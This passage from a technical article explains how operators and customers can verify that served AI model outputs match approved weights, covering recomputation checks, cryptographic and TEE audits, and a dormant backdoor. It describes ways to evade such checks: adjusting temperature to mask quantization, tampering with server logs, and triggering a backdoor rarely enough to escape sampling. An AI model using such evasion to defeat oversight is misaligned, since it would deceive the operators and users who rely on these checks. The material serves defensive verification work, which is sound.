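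| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights quantized to four bits | 0.792 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Key-value cache quantized to eight bits | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.718 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

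The paper's headline score, above 0.999 for detecting four-bit quantization within 300 tokens, was calculated without a limit on false alarms. With the limit, the check needs about 1,000 tokens, which is still only two or three long answers. The check could not detect the temperature change when the honest baseline included several kinds of hardware, but a few thousand tokens were enough when the provider and the verifier used the same GPUs and software.

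Rinberg and colleagues measured how much data a thief could hide in a model's answers without the check detecting it. They generated answers of up to 500 tokens to 500 real user prompts, using models with about 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check left less than 0.5% of the answers' information capacity for hidden data. They estimate that smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days with the check, instead of about one day without it.

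The paper gives the false-positive rate as 10⁻² in one place and 10⁻² percent in another. An operator that re-runs 1,000 answers a day, each 500 tokens long, would get about 5,000 false flags a day at the first rate, too many for a security team to investigate, and a manageable 50 at the second.

About 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens in the Qwen3-30B-A3B experiments also got the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore rate a token with a bad score as only "suspicious" if it was among the model's top few choices before the random numbers were added, and as "dangerous" if it was far down the model's list.

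### Would it have caught Anthropic's faults?

Karvonen and colleagues tested a simulated bug that resembles the third fault. For 1% of tokens, the software ignored the model's probabilities and picked at random from its top two or top 32 choices. The check caught both versions in Llama 3.1 8B with fairly small batches. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it missed the top-two version when it averaged all the gaps, but caught it reliably within 10,000 tokens when it counted only the largest ones. These results support the paper's recommendation to run several versions of the score side by side.

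The check should also have caught the stray Thai and Chinese characters, because a model running correctly would almost never produce them in an English answer. It is less clear whether the check would have caught the misrouted requests, because the postmortem doesn't show how much the long-context servers' answers differed.

The sample has to include some affected answers, and the formula given earlier for test prompts gives the number to re-run. For a 99% chance of including at least one, an operator needs to re-run about 460 answers when 1% are affected, the example Rinberg and colleagues use. It would need about 570 at the 0.8% rate at which Anthropic misrouted requests in early August, and 27 at the 16% rate in the worst hour. An operator that re-ran 1,000 answers a day would probably have sampled a misrouted request on the first day, more than three weeks before Anthropic began investigating.

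The trusted server also has to differ from the fleet. If it had used the same TPU software, it might have reproduced the third fault and accepted the bad answers. Anthropic found that the faulty operation gave correct results on CPUs, so a trusted server with different hardware would have been better at catching the fault. But different hardware also causes more rounding differences, so the check needs a wider tolerance.

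An attacker on the inference server would try to defeat the logging or the sampling instead. If the server wrote its own log, it could send the user one answer and record another, so the gateway has to keep the log. The attacker also mustn't be able to choose the seeds, tamper with the trusted server, or predict which answers it will pick to check. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the check on isolated machines with simple code, which is practical because the check doesn't have to be fast.

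Neither paper tested speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. An operator using it would have to log how each token was chosen and adapt the check to its own implementation.

### Proofs and audits for secret weights

An operator with the reference weights can check outputs by recomputation, but a customer of a closed model doesn't have those weights. The provider could in principle send a cryptographic proof with each answer, but these proofs take far too long to generate for most uses. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with up to 13 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that the proofs for a 2,000-token answer would take about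 18 days, plus 23 days of preparatory work.

Anchuri and colleagues reduce the proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a small part of the computation. The provider publishes a Merkle root of the weights in advance. For each answer, it sends another root covering the output of every neuron. The verifier picks a random neuron in the final layer and asks the provider to reveal its value, the values that fed into it and the weights between them. The verifier recalculates the neuron's value, then moves to a random neuron in the previous layer and repeats the check until it reaches the input.

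The researchers had first tried checking single neurons at random, but this often failed to expose a wrong answer because the differences between two models tended to appear only in the later layers. In tests on ResNet-18 and Llama-2-7B, the path check detected substituted models, and the researchers' attempts to forge a convincing computation failed.

The formal argument covers a provider that runs a substantially different model, but leaves open whether the method can stop a provider from making arbitrary changes to a language model's output. The method is poorly suited to detecting small edits. A path that picks one neuron per layer with equal probability would include one of the seven neurons in the Lazarus edit about once in 1,700 tries. The proofs are also somewhat larger than full cryptographic proofs, and they reveal some weights and internal values, which a company with a secret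 model may not accept.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) presents AFTUNE, which keeps the weights secret by recomputing inside a TEE on the provider's side. AFTUNE divides the model's layers into blocks. During each run, the provider saves the values that pass between blocks and sends the client their hashes. Later, the client picks a block to check. The TEE loads only that block's weights, recomputes the block from its saved inputs, and tells the client only whether the result matches the saved output within a floating-point tolerance.

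The model runs at full speed on ordinary accelerators, and the TEE can be an ordinary CPU because it handles one block at a time. The provider has to hash and store the values at each block boundary, an overhead that Jin and colleagues describe as modest. Larger blocks reduce this overhead but need more protected memory. The client also checks only some of the blocks, so it can miss cheating. If a model has ten blocks, the provider cheats in one, and the client checks one block per answer, each check has a 10% chance of catching it, so the client needs 22 checks for a 90% chance. Quantizing the whole model would be much easier to catch because it would affect every block.

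### What customers can test

With an open-weight model, a customer can run a trusted copy and compare its outputs with the provider's. If the customer sets the temperature to zero, the provider should always choose the most probable token, so no seed is needed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this method to test five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 output tokens each, and compared the results with their own runs at several levels of quantization.

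Groq's answers were close to those of the full 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of the 8-bit version, as each company advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A high score therefore shows that a provider's setup differs from the reference, but its model may not be worse.

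This test can't catch a provider that serves the real model at temperature zero and a cheaper one the rest of the time. To check ordinary traffic, the customer needs the provider to accept a seed and to say how it samples tokens.

Other tests need no seed. One compares many answers from the provider with many from a trusted copy to see whether the two sets differ statistically. Another compares one answer from the provider for each prompt with about 100 from the trusted copy, to see whether the provider's answers rank among them as chance would predict. Karvonen and colleagues report that the second test can't reliably tell an eight-bit model from the original.

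Statistical tests are also easier to cheat. A simple one measures how probable the output tokens are, on average, under the trusted model. Quantization shifts this average, but a provider can shift it back by adjusting the temperature. In the experiments, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.89 hid four-bit quantization from this test almost completely, but the seed-based check still detected it.

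Quality varies between providers. Karvonen and colleagues cite figures from Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, showing that some companies serving the model matched the reference only 61% to 72% of the time on a rough measure of tool use. A customer using a closed model can repeat the same prompts over time and look for changes, but can't tell whether the model was the right one to begin with.

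### A dormant backdoor

Checking outputs is much weaker against a backdoor like Lazarus. The following is a calculation from the sampling rate, not a result from an experiment. If an operator re-runs 0.1% of answers at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one of n triggered requests is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The chance of sampling at least one triggered request reaches 50% at 693 such requests and 99% at about 4,600. An attacker who needs the trigger only once has a 99.9% chance of avoiding the sample. A widespread trigger, such as a date, is riskier for the attacker. If 10,000 sessions contained it, the operator would expect to re-run about ten.

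Re-running untriggered requests probably wouldn't reveal the edit, because it barely changes the model's ordinary answers and the gaps could easily be smaller than the tolerance for rounding differences. An operator could lower the tolerance by using identical hardware, but there would still be no gap to measure if the edit never changed which token is selected.

If the sample includes a triggered request, the planted command should stand out, because the clean model would be very unlikely to write it. The operator has to look at the largest gaps, since averaging over a long session could hide a command of 20 tokens. By then the agent may already have run the command. Rinberg and colleagues mention holding answers back until they pass the check, but this would delay the user and require checking every answer, which would take perhaps a tenth to a third of the compute needed to generate it.

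### Faults that only one check catches

A digest of the weights in memory reveals a backdoor at the next check, even if no one has triggered it, but it can't detect serving bugs like Anthropic's, no matter how many answers they ruin.

| Fault | Digest of the weights in memory | Re-running a sample of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Software bug or wrong setting | Misses it | Catches it, if the trusted server doesn't share the bug |
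| Chip that calculates wrongly | Misses it | Catches it once the sample includes enough of that chip's bad answers |
| Quantized copy in place of the approved model | Catches it | Catches a four-bit copy within about 1,000 tokens |
| Flipped bit with little effect on answers | Catches it | Probably misses it |
| Backdoor added after approval | Catches it | Misses it until the sample includes a triggered request |
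| Backdoor already in the approved weights | Misses it | Misses it, because the trusted server has the same backdoor |

A failed output check also doesn't show what went wrong. Camargo (2026) proves in *The Invisible Editorial Layer* that a model's outputs alone can't show whether its weights or the serving software caused a change. Suppose a model answers "yes" and "no" with equal probability, but users get "yes" 80% of the time. Someone may have retrained the model to give those odds, or the serving software may be adding 0.47 to the score for "yes" and subtracting 0.92 from the score for "no", which produces the same odds. An operator can tell the two cases apart by hashing the weights in memory.
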